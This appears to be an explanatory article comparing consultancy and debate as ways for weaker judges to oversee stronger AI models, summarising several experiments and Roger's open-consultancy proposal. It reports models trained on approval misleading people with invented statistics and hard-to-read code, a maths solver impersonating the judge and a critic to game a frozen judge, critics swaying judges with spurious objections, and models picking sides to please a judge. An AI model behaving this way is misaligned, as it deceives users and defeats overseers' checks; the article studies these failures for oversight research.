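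## What happens when consultants become more persuasive?

Developers can make a consultant more persuasive by using a stronger model, by having the model write several replies and keeping the most convincing one, or by training it on the judge's verdicts. In the main experiment on consultancy, the first two methods made model judges less accurate, while training left their accuracy roughly unchanged. The worst results come from simpler set-ups, in which a model trained to win approval learned to convince people and other models of wrong answers. The judge asked no questions in those set-ups, so the results are indirect evidence about consultancy.

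### Keeping the most convincing of sixteen replies

In 2024, Khan and colleagues varied how persuasive the consultant was on a hidden-passage task. Their strongest consultant was GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection, in which the model wrote sixteen versions of each reply and a second copy, which could not see the story, picked the one it rated most likely to appeal to the judge. The selection did not use the correct answer, so it favoured convincing replies whether or not they were true.

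| Judge | Alone | With a consultant | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Both kinds of judge were more accurate with a consultant than alone, which fits the earlier argument that a judge who starts near 50% has little accuracy to lose. If each win earned one point, a consultant facing human judges would have earned 56 more points per hundred sessions by telling the truth than by lying. The same calculation for people judging alone gives 20 points, but that figure comes from a separate run with only 24 questions.

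As the number of versions to select from rose, consultants won more often and the model judge's accuracy fell. In debates, the same kind of selection made the judge more accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so selection had more room to improve the arguments for wrong answers.

Some of the fall is simple arithmetic. Let h be the share of truthful consultants that the judge believes, and d the share of lying ones. If each kind appears half the time, then

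win rate = (h + d) / 2 and accuracy = ½ + (h − d) / 2.

The shares of truthful and lying consultants that the judge believes must each be between 0 and 1, so accuracy can be at most 1 − |win rate − ½|. A consultant that wins 90% of its sessions limits the judge to 60% accuracy, because it must win at least 80% of the sessions in which it lies. Arnesen and colleagues report that the judge in this experiment agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. At exactly 90%, an accuracy of 54% would mean that the judge believed 94% of the truthful consultants and 86% of the lying ones. Truthful consultants that are already believed 94% of the time have little room to improve, so further persuasive skill mainly produces more successful lies. Debate between two copies of a model doesn't limit accuracy in this way, because one copy's win is always the other's loss and the average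 win rate stays at 50%.

When Khan and colleagues used stronger models as judges, accuracy rose clearly in debate but hardly at all in consultancy. Taking the majority of several verdicts by the same model raised accuracy by 4 points in debate but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. A majority vote reduces random errors, but it doesn't correct a judge's tendency to agree with its consultant. Pooling the verdicts of different people raised accuracy under both protocols, presumably because people don't all make the same mistakes.

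A debater's persuasiveness depended more on the choice of model than on selection. People also found Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 consultants significantly less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo consultants, even with selection. But they found the two weaker models about equally persuasive, although model judges had rated Claude 2.1 far above GPT-3.5. Models and people evidently aren't persuaded by quite the same things, so the downward trend found with a model judge may not fully carry over to people.

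### Training a consultant on the judge's verdicts

Training can change what a model writes, while selection can only pick from what it already writes. In 2023, Anthropic reported an early attempt at such training on a hidden-passage task, in which it used reinforcement learning to train versions of Claude 2 to argue for either answer. The judge read an argument for each answer, much as in double consultancy. Training made the arguments more convincing, and selecting among samples made them more convincing still. Stronger arguments did not make the judge much more or less accurate.

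Arnesen and colleagues were the first to train consultants and debaters and compare the two. They started with a small model, Llama 3 8B, and taught it the format using transcripts from earlier experiments. Then they had it write two alternative speeches for the same side of the same question, and estimated how confident the judge would be in that side at the end of the session after each speech. The training, a variant of a method called direct preference optimisation, pushes the model towards the speech with the higher estimate. If r₁ and r₂ are the two estimates, the model should learn to prefer the first speech with probability

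1 / (1 + exp(−γ(r₁ − r₂))),

where γ was 10 for consultancy. A speech that leaves the judge at 70% should therefore beat one that leaves it at 60% about 73% of the time. Here too, the correct answer plays no part in the reward.

The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts. They trained it because the ordinary version sided with the untrained consultant 72% of the time, and they wanted a judge whose verdicts would account for the consultant being right only half the time. The trained judge sided with the untrained consultant in 36% of sessions and with the fully trained one in about half (the paper gives both 50% and 52%).

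Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶), while consultancy training produced no visible trend. But a flat accuracy can hide a large change in how often lies succeed. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right in 68% of consultancies. If its accuracy was 68% at both the start and the end, the formulas above imply that the share of lying consultants it believed nearly doubled, from 18% to 32%. The share of truthful consultants it believed rose by the same 14 points, from 54% to 68%, which kept accuracy flat.

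Training also changed how the two models quoted the story. The trained debater quoted 96% more words than the untrained one. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, although this drop varied so much that it was barely statistically significant. In its second speech, 98% of what it quoted repeated its first. The researchers then tested the models with GPT-4o, a judge that had not been used in training. Debaters who did well with one judge also did well with the other (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. Much of what the consultant learned seems to have been how to please the judge used in training.

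That judge couldn't ask questions, so the protocol amounted to a single argument split across two speeches. Otherwise, the judge could have requested a new quotation as soon as the second speech repeated the first.

### How much of debate's lead comes from hearing both sides?

Arnesen and colleagues used two variants of consultancy to separate the possible causes. In double consultancy, the judge reads the cases for both answers together. In ensembled consultancy, the judge hears one consultant for each answer in separate sessions, and the experimenters average the results.

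The judge in the earlier example gives 80% to a true answer after hearing it defended and 60% to a false one. In ordinary consultancy, this judge is right only half the time. Ensembling averages the probabilities the judge gives the true answer in the two sessions. These are 80% and 40%, so the average is 60% and the final judgment favors the true answer. Averaging corrects for a judge who agrees too readily, provided that the case for the true answer is at least somewhat stronger.

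| Protocol | Judge accuracy | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | A case for each answer, judged separately |
| Double consultancy | 75% | Direct comparison of the two cases |
| Debate | 77% | Replies to the opponent, and models trained for debate |

In this experiment, seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate therefore came from the judge hearing both sides, without either side answering the other. Rebuttal may explain little of the remaining two points, because the debaters had also trained differently, and judges were as accurate after one speech per side as after two. Arnesen and colleagues found few signs that refutation changed the judge's mind.

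Double consultancy improved no more with training than single consultancy did. Judges reached better verdicts when they heard both sides at the end, but this didn't make the consultants' training more useful, because the model had still learned its arguments in sessions with no opponent.

### Do trained models also mislead people?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing to people. The model either chose an answer to a reading question and argued for it, or wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers did not assign it a false answer or tell it to deceive. Human evaluators then judged whether the answer or program was right. They could read the story but could not question the model, and they had only three minutes to check an answer or ten to check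 a program.

For reading, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model against two reward models. One imitated people who had judged arguments in Khan and colleagues' experiments, and the other imitated users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies. For programming, they rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because the evaluators in a pilot had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

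| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators approve a wrong output, before and after | All evaluation errors, before and after | Change in overall approval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judges of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena users | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 |

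The models hardly became more correct. If we treat correctness as constant, we can use the last two columns to estimate how approvals of wrong and correct outputs changed. Approving a wrong output raises both approval and errors, while approving a correct one raises approval and lowers errors. By this estimate, for every hundred outputs in programming, evaluators approved about 14 more wrong programs and no more correct ones. With the Chatbot Arena reward, they approved about 8 more wrong answers and 1 more correct one per hundred. With the reward based on judges of arguments, they approved about 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer correct ones, which left their judgments less accurate than a coin flip.

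Laziness doesn't explain this, because evaluators of the reading answers used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models gave more right answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning as such.

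Before training, the reading model often exposed its errors by defending one answer and then drifting to the other. After training, its wrong arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence looked more relevant. In one case it invented statistics about open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on tests, which the programs passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program.

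The programming result is less surprising, since rewarding a model for passing two simple tests strongly encourages it to write programs that do only that. The reading results are harder to dismiss because both rewards came from human judgements. But the models were small even for 2024, and people with more time might catch more errors.

### A mathematics model and its frozen judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues followed such training from start to finish, with stronger models and an AI judge. Their solver, a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, worked on competition mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself and was not trained during the experiment. It read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. The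 solver started out slightly worse at mathematics than the judge but soon became better.

In this baseline, the solver makes a single argument, with no critic and no questions from the judge. The solver chooses its own answer, so when it defends a wrong one, it may simply be mistaken.

The solver's reward kept rising after its accuracy peaked at 72.6%, and the judge got steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts have no relation to the truth. The judge never changed, so the decline came entirely from changes in what it read.

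The solutions had come to contain a lot of text aimed at the judge. The solver adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps, and sometimes declared a problem flawed. It also wrote commentary that posed as the judge's reasoning or as approval from a critic, though this protocol had no critic. Such impersonation appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly just repeated the solver's steps.

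In one published example, a judge accepted a solver's wrong answer to a problem about a secretary who always types the letter on top of a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, letter 8 is typed by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible orders of the afternoon's typing. The solver noticed that any subset of letters 1 to 7 might be left, which gives 2⁷ = 128 sets, but it wrongly assumed that letter 9 always comes next. Letter 9 might already be typed, or might arrive later in the afternoon. If k of the earlier letters are left, letter 9 can go in any of k + 1 places or be absent, and adding up these k + 2 possibilities over all the sets gives the correct answer, 704. The solver followed its answer of 128 with pages of invented reactions, including "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win", and the judge called the reasoning sound.

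Two attempts to fix the problem without a critic failed. Asking the solver for short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one sped up the reward hacking, apparently because the judge preferred solutions for reasons unrelated to correctness. Double consultancy also showed the judge two cases and succeeded, but those cases always defended different answers, whereas two solutions by the same solver may contain the same mistake.

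In another experiment, the researchers told the solver to give a wrong final answer and hide the error. During training, the solver stopped following this instruction and went back to solving the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as before. They think this happened because a correct solution was the easier way to convince the judge. A consultant assigned a false answer gets no reward when the judge believes the true one, so it can raise its score only by arguing for the false answer more persuasively.

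### A critic can exploit the judge too

In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticises the solution and earns whatever share of the votes the solver loses. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. A solver trained with an answer checker, which can't be persuaded, reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, accuracy with a critic stayed near its peak instead of declining. This is valuable on tasks without an answer key, because nobody can tell when to stop training.

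Some of the delay in reward hacking may reflect slower learning. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver's solutions.

The critic also needed a length limit. In preliminary runs without one, its critiques grew until it won on almost every problem, because their sheer length swayed the judge. In a companion post, Kenton and colleagues write that accuracy collapsed in those runs. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limits, it used bold type and capital letters and complained about the wording of problems. Some critics were instructed to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training they hardly ever did, because they got no reward for agreeing.

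Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment that had a similar design but used a Qwen model and easier mathematics problems. The solver again became more accurate, but the critic learned to sway the judge with spurious objections, and this reward hacking grew worse over time. An opponent can evidently improve the solver's answers while making the judge's verdicts less reliable. That may be acceptable in a training method, where only the solver's answers matter in the end, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on the verdicts themselves.

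It can be hard to persuade a weak judge of the truth. In a further test, the researchers trained a critic using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or erratic. If truthful consultants face the same difficulty, training them may improve the judge's accuracy less than their knowledge would suggest.

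### Can selection stand in for training?

Training runs are expensive, so it would be convenient if selecting among samples gave the same picture. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, tried this in 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the solver and a weaker Qwen model as the judge. For each problem, the solver wrote 50 solutions and the judge scored them. The researchers then calculated what would happen if someone drew n of the 50 at random, with repeats allowed, and kept the one with the highest score. A solution that ranks r-th from the bottom gets chosen with probability

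(r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ.

The judge's favourite solution has a 2% chance of being chosen when n is 1 and a 33% chance when n is 20. When n is 20, there is an 88% chance that the chosen solution is one of the judge's top five.

On competitive programming problems, stronger selection made the judge more likely to approve the chosen solution and made that solution less likely to be correct. On ARC-AGI puzzles, where the solver infers a rule from coloured grids, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. So selecting for a weak judge's approval can raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether the solutions the judge rates highest on a given task are also correct.

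Adding a critic repaired the damage on the programming problems. Selecting the most effective critiques made no further measurable difference, but the experiment used only 28 problems and could easily have missed a small effect. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, report that critics that didn't train alongside the solver did no better than having no critic. Both findings may be right, because a solver that has trained for many steps is much harder for a fixed critic to counter than one whose best samples were only selected.

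The main limitation, which Arcadia Alignment acknowledges, is that selection treats each problem separately, whereas training can produce a trick that works on all of them, such as impersonating the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that gains in the judge's approval carried over to new problems more easily than gains from training on correct answers. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, while mathematical skill is more specific. If so, an experiment based on selection will tend to understate the effect that training a consultant has on its judge.

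### What would training do to a consultant who faces questions?

| Experiment | How persuasiveness increased | Who chose the answer | Could the judge ask questions? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Stronger models, selection | Experimenter | Yes | Judge less accurate |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Training | Experimenter | No | No trend in accuracy |
| Wen and colleagues | Training | Model | No | People approved more wrong outputs |
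| Kenton and colleagues | Training | Model | No | Judge and solver both less accurate after an early peak |
| Arcadia Alignment | Selection | Model | No | Solver less accurate on programming, more accurate on puzzles |

None of these experiments combines training with a judge who asks questions. Khan and colleagues came closest, with a consultant that had to respond to the judge and whose responses were selected for being most likely to win. Their experiment shows that optimising a consultant can make a judge less accurate even when the judge asks questions, but it used models from 2023 and a judge that agreed with almost anything.

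Letting the judge ask questions would probably expose some of the habits that training produced in other setups. A consultant that repeats its quotations, as the one trained by Arnesen and colleagues did, looks evasive when the judge asks for another passage. But the judge's reaction to each answer would also affect the reward, so the consultant could learn to supply a new but irrelevant passage on request, or learn which answers make a particular judge stop asking. A frozen judge model that tends to ask the same few questions would be especially easy to prepare for.

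The flat result in the one experiment that trained consultants is only limited reassurance, because training stopped when the consultant was winning about half of its sessions. At that win rate, the judge could still be right every time. A larger model trained for longer might win 80% of its sessions against the same judge, and the judge could then be right at most 70% of the time, whatever questions it asked.

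## What changes when the consultant chooses its own answer?

Judges usually reach more accurate verdicts when the consultant chooses its own answer, because a capable model mostly chooses correctly. But judges may not be able to tell when it has chosen wrongly. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, model judges believed a consultant about as readily when it defended a wrong answer it had chosen as when it defended a right one.

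Assigning answers by coin flip often makes a consultant defend an answer it would never have given itself. Elasky and colleagues argue that this can make consultancy artificially weak, so they instead compare debate with open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

### Can a reward for being convincing produce honest answers?

Roger's *Open consultancy* describes how to train an expert that its developers don't trust. The expert picks one of two answers and writes a justification. A non-expert judge reads it and estimates how likely the chosen answer is to be right, and that estimate is the expert's reward. After training, the judge is no longer needed. People ask the expert which answer it would defend on a new question, and they accept that answer.

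A consultant that has learned to maximise its reward defends whichever answer, true or false, it can make more convincing to its judge. If that is the true answer, it defends the truth even if it would rather deceive people, because lying would get it less reward. The method therefore relies on the truth being easier to argue for.

In one of Roger's toy models, the judge's reactions are mostly noise that the expert can't predict. As an invented example, justifications for the true answer might average 62 points for convincingness and those for the false answer 60, with a standard deviation of 20 for both.

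| Protocol | Correct if the truth averages 62 and the falsehood 60 | Correct if the truth averages 60 and the falsehood 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, where the judge picks the higher-scoring case | 53% | 47% |
| Assigned consultancy, where the judge accepts any case above 61 | 52% | 48% |
| Open consultancy, after training | 100% | 0% |

The debate judge compares one case for each side, and the noise almost hides a two-point difference. The open consultant can't predict the noise, so its best policy is always to defend the side that scores higher on average. Training in effect averages the judge's reactions over many sessions, which removes the judge's random errors but also turns a slight bias towards falsehood into a wrong answer every time.

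If the truth is more convincing on 80% of questions, and the expert can tell which answer is more convincing, open consultancy gives the right answer 80% of the time. Learning to tell could take a lot of training, because with so much noise, the two-point difference would reach two standard errors only after about 800 pairs of justifications.

Roger acknowledges that assigned consultancy is better when the truth is no more convincing than the lie. If T equals F, an open consultant can give the wrong answer every time, while an assigned one leaves the judge at 50% accuracy. Roger argues that anyone who knew this about a question should choose at random instead of consulting an AI. But a judge who needs an expert may not know in advance where they are easy to fool.

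Choosing its own answer also lets the consultant reason before committing to one. Suppose only a long computation can settle whether a mathematical statement is true. A consultant with an assigned answer has little reason to do the computation in front of the judge, because the result may contradict the answer it has to defend. An open consultant does best by working through the computation and then defending the result.

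The judge must ignore that the expert chose the answer. A judge that learned the expert was nearly always right would give every answer close to the full reward, and the expert would learn nothing from further training. Roger therefore suggests training the judge on consultants whose answers are assigned by coin flip, using similar questions with known answers.

Roger also lists weaknesses that open consultancy shares with debate. An AI that needs only a few wrong answers to cause a catastrophe might give them before training corrects it. An AI could also avoid trying its best arguments for the truth, which would prevent training from reinforcing them.

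### Objections to Roger's proposal

A researcher who had used the 50/50 rule in experiments replied under the post that the rule was meant to keep comparisons between protocols fair. The researcher had never intended assigned consultancy as a practical way to get answers.

The same reply pointed out that debate can be open too. If training also rewards the model for choosing an answer that wins the debate, the model will learn to choose the answer it expects to win with and defend it against the next most promising one. Comparing open consultancy with assigned debate therefore gives consultancy an advantage that debate could also have.

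Roger agreed that debate could have the same benefit, and accepted assigned consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for researchers trying to make debate work. But Roger still thought that researchers asking how best to use an untrusted expert should compare debate with its best alternative.

Another commenter questioned whether the truth is more convincing than a falsehood in consultancy. An expert can write a plausible argument that √3 is irrational and another that it is rational, and a non-expert who sees only one may accept either. Both arguments can therefore be highly convincing in consultancy, whereas in a debate the judge has to choose between them, so making one more convincing makes the other less so.

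This example is a better objection to assigned consultancy than to Roger's version. A judge who gives the sound argument 90% and the faulty one 85% will accept both, but a trained open consultant still gets a higher reward for the sound one. Roger's method fails only if the faulty argument scores at least as high, which could easily happen when nobody points out the faulty step. Roger conceded that open consultancy will probably work less well than debate for very capable AIs, but thought only experiments could show when the difference starts to matter.

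The 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes close to testing Roger's argument, although the judge asked no questions and the problems weren't limited to two possible answers. At first, correct solutions won approval more easily, as the argument predicts, but that advantage disappeared with continued training against a fixed judge.

### Models choose the side they expect the judge to like

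Roger also assumes that a model will choose the side it can argue most convincingly, even if it believes the other. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found that models often do something like this without special training. They asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, for their views on moral dilemmas and contentious opinion questions, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. They then described a judge whose personality clashed with the model's view and asked the model which side it wanted to defend.

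The models often switched to the side that suited the judge when they were given a description of the judge, but rarely switched without one. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they were going to be consultants than when they were going to face an opponent, while the two OpenAI models did the opposite.

The judge that actually heard the arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no assigned personality. All four models were more persuasive when they defended their original views. This fits the idea that sincere arguments have an advantage, but Haiku may have shared the models' opinions. On average, it picked the same side in 78% of the consultancy sessions on a question, even though the consultants argued for both sides. The questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether a model would abandon a fact as readily as a moral opinion.

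### When an accurate verdict is useless as a reward

For open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues reused the sessions in which the consultant had been assigned an answer. They asked the consultant each question directly, treated its reply as its choice, and kept only the sessions in which it had defended that answer. The consultant chose correctly on 88% of questions with a passage hidden from the judge, 84% of text questions that the judge could see in full, and 71% of questions with images.

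Kenton and colleagues corrected their first published results, which had understated judges' accuracy in open consultancy. The corrected paper still reports that the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or wrong answer.

Judges did even worse with the consultant's own mistakes than with the false answers it was told to defend. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average, while the coin flip also assigns it false answers to easy questions, where a judge can spot them. An experiment with assigned false answers may therefore overestimate how well people or models would catch a consultant's real mistakes.

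Suppose that a consultant chooses correctly 84% of the time, and that the judge believes it in 90% of sessions whether it is right or wrong. The judge is correct when it accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, so its accuracy is

0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1 = 0.77.

The table compares this judge with two other judges who hear the same consultant. The last column assumes the consultant earns one point whenever the judge believes it.

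| Judge | Believes right answers | Believes wrong answers | Accuracy | Extra reward for being right, per hundred answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally trusting either way | 90% | 90% | 77% | 0 points |
| More discerning | 80% | 40% | 77% | 40 points |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 84% | 0 points |

The equally trusting judge and the discerning judge are about equally accurate, but only the discerning judge rewards the consultant more for being right. If the consultant guessed instead of working out its answers, it would be right half the time. The equally trusting judge would still give it 90 points per hundred answers, while the discerning judge would give it 60 instead of 74. The judge who accepts everything is the most accurate of the three, but also gives no extra reward for being right.

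Kenton and colleagues found a similar conflict when they gave the consultant an opponent. In their open debates, a second copy of the model argued against the chosen answer. Judges caught many more wrong choices than in open consultancy, but they also rejected more right ones, so their overall accuracy did not improve. It was lower on hidden-passage questions, and on the other tasks it was about the same for the strongest judge and lower for the weaker ones.

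These results don't test Roger's proposal, because nobody trained the consultant to be convincing. The consultant also didn't choose an answer with the judge in mind, since the researchers inferred its choice from what it said when asked directly.

### What a critic adds to a one-sided defence

Elasky and colleagues tried to make a weak judge's verdicts more useful as rewards when a stronger model from the same family writes the solutions. In open consultancy, the stronger model defended its solution in two speeches. In their version of debate, a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic, reading the solution and stating whether it agreed. Both copies then gave two speeches. Because the critic could agree, it didn't have to invent objections to a correct solution.

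The problems were 976 competitive programming tasks, with hidden tests for checking solutions, and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The judge could see each problem in full.

The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which is the average of two scores. Let A be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, R the number of incorrect solutions it rejects, and E its total number of wrong verdicts. Then

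macro-F1 = ½ × [2A / (2A + E) + 2R / (2R + E)].

A perfect judge has a macro-F1 of 1. A judge that accepted every solution Opus 4.6 wrote for the puzzles would be right on most of them, but its macro-F1 would be 0.38, the average of an F1 of 0.76 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones.

| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Solution only | Solution and defence | With a critic | Gain over defence (points) |
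|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | +14 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | +16 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | +1 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0 |

The critic made a large difference in three of the five pairings and no detectable difference in the other two, where the data rule out gains above about 3 to 5 points. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14 points to 7, so the three gains range from 7 to 16 points.

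The published error rates show how the defence affected the puzzle judges. The last column again counts one point for each accepted solution.

| Judge and what it read | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions accepted | Accuracy | Extra reward for being right, per hundred solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, solution only | 47 of 72 | 19 of 47 | 63% | 25 points |
| Opus 4.5, with defence | 69 of 72 | 33 of 47 | 70% | 26 points |
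| Opus 4.5, with critic | 71 of 72 | 22 of 47 | 81% | 52 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash, solution only | 62 of 75 | 16 of 45 | 76% | 47 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with defence | 74 of 75 | 22 of 45 | 81% | 50 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with critic | 75 of 75 | 10 of 45 | 92% | 78 points |

The defence made the Opus judge 7 points more accurate but hardly changed the reward for being right. It led the judge to accept 22 more correct solutions and 14 more incorrect ones. Elasky and colleagues call accepting wrong solutions over-endorsement, and they found it was the main kind of error when judges heard only one side. The critic's objections reduced over-endorsement without making the judges reject more correct solutions. On the programming tasks, the judge in the larger Qwen pairing accepted more than 60% of incorrect solutions with or without a defence, so the defence wasn't the main cause of over-endorsement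 there.

### When does a critic help?

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic must classify solutions better than the judge does from reading the solution alone, and that the judge must check what the critic says instead of just summarising it.

One programming task was to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given sum of subtree sizes, where a node's subtree is the node and everything below it. With three nodes, the smallest possible sum is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the program rejected only sums below 3. Without the critic, the judge reran the examples in the problem statement and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge confirmed it with a new example and rejected the program.

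The gpt-oss judge wrongly dismissed a similar objection. A program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the correct answer was 1. The critic identified this case but misstated what the program would print. The judge then accepted the program with 99% confidence, falsely claiming that the code contained a special rule for zero.

To see how common such behaviour was, the researchers had Claude Opus review the judges' written reasoning. Among correct verdicts, the judges in the three successful pairings did their own checks in at least 91% of cases after reading a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. No person checked Opus's reviews. Both conditions failed in the same two of the five pairings, so these results can't show whether each condition matters separately.

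Some evidence also suggests that judges who seem to check the critic mostly follow it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that the judge in the larger Qwen pairing had a recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Critics probably make their mistakes on harder problems, which would explain some of the drop, but the post suggests that the judge is likely "just rubber stamping". If so, the critic improves the verdicts because it classifies solutions better than the judge does, and a critic that learned to mislead would have just as much influence on the judge.

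Adding a second consultant didn't make up for the lack of a critic. On the programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues had two consultants independently write and defend their own solutions. For the larger Qwen pairing, macro-F1 rose by 2 points, which could be chance (p = .24), and for the smaller one it fell by 6 (p = .003). Two freely chosen solutions can both be wrong, unlike the paired cases in double consultancy, and neither consultant has to look for mistakes in the other's work.

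A better judge replaced much of the critic's contribution. When Qwen3.5-122B judged its own family's work, macro-F1 with a one-sided defence rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while the score with a critic stayed almost the same, so the critic's advantage fell to 3 points. The original prompt told the judge to treat the defence as biased and to construct its own test. Removing these and two related instructions also raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's score with a defence, to 0.774, apparently because they had led it to reject correct solutions. The gpt-oss judge did worse without them, so neither prompt suits every model.

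The researchers later added difficult mathematics problems. On these, reading a defence of the solution lowered macro-F1 by 7 to 11 points for all three judges tested, compared with reading the solution alone. For gpt-oss-20B, adding a critic raised macro-F1 by 6 points over the one-sided defence, but this only returned the judge to the level it had reached with the solution alone. For that judge, removing the consultant's speeches would have worked as well as adding a critic and used less compute.

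One commenter objected that letting the critic agree makes the setup a "scaffolded grader" rather than a debate. The objection is fair if the aim is to test whether the true answer wins when two opponents argue. The experiments are more informative about what a second opinion adds to a model's defence of its own work, but they don't show what would happen if the writer and critic were trained against each other.

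### Ordinary assistants also choose what to defend

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* compares ordinary chatbot use to consultancy. Chatbot use is closer to open consultancy, because the assistant picks the answer it defends. Roger says RLHF training is also already close to open consultancy, with two main differences. The reward usually depends on more than how convincing an answer is, and the reward model may have learned the true answers to many of the questions. The second difference gives some protection on questions that people can already answer, but none on those they can't.

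Recchia and colleagues tested 192 people in this position, using questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. They told participants that the model was usually but not always correct. Everyone could talk to the model freely, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments made participants more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

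There was no overall gain partly because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong. A 12-point improvement in people's accuracy on its mistakes would be cancelled out if they became just 4 points less accurate on its correct answers. A user who only wants the right answer would then gain nothing, but for a developer who trains the assistant on users' approval, the gap between the reward for a right answer and the reward for a wrong one would widen by 8 points.

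Online research didn't solve the problem either. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched them online, some with guidance from the model and some without. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. If a developer had used the participants' confidence as a reward, their online research would have increased the reward for wrong answers.

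## When can a judge rely on a single adviser who may lie?

A judge can rely on a single adviser who may lie if the judge knows what evidence should exist, or can run checks that a false claim will probably fail whatever the adviser says. Economists have shown that a sceptical buyer can learn everything a seller knows, even if the seller is free to hide bad news, and computer scientists have shown that a weak verifier can catch a far more powerful liar by asking random questions. Consultancy rarely meets the conditions for either result.

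### When silence counts as bad news

In an invented example, the seller of a used car holds an official inspection certificate with a grade from 1 to 4. The grades are equally common, and a car is worth £1,000 times its grade. The seller can show or withhold the certificate but can't forge one. A trusting buyer would pay the average value, £2,500, for a car whose certificate is withheld. At that price, sellers with grades 3 and 4 do better by showing theirs, so the remaining cars are worth only £1,500 on average. Once buyers offer £1,500, sellers with grade 2 show their certificates too. That leaves only grade 1, so a buyer who sees no certificate should pay £1,000.

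Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved this for a salesman with any number of facts about a product. The salesman earns more the more the buyer buys, and he may hide facts or describe them vaguely, but he can't misstate them. Since he could always disclose everything, he never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than the full facts would. A rational buyer's estimates are also correct on average, so if none are too low, none can be too high, and the estimate for every product must match the full facts.

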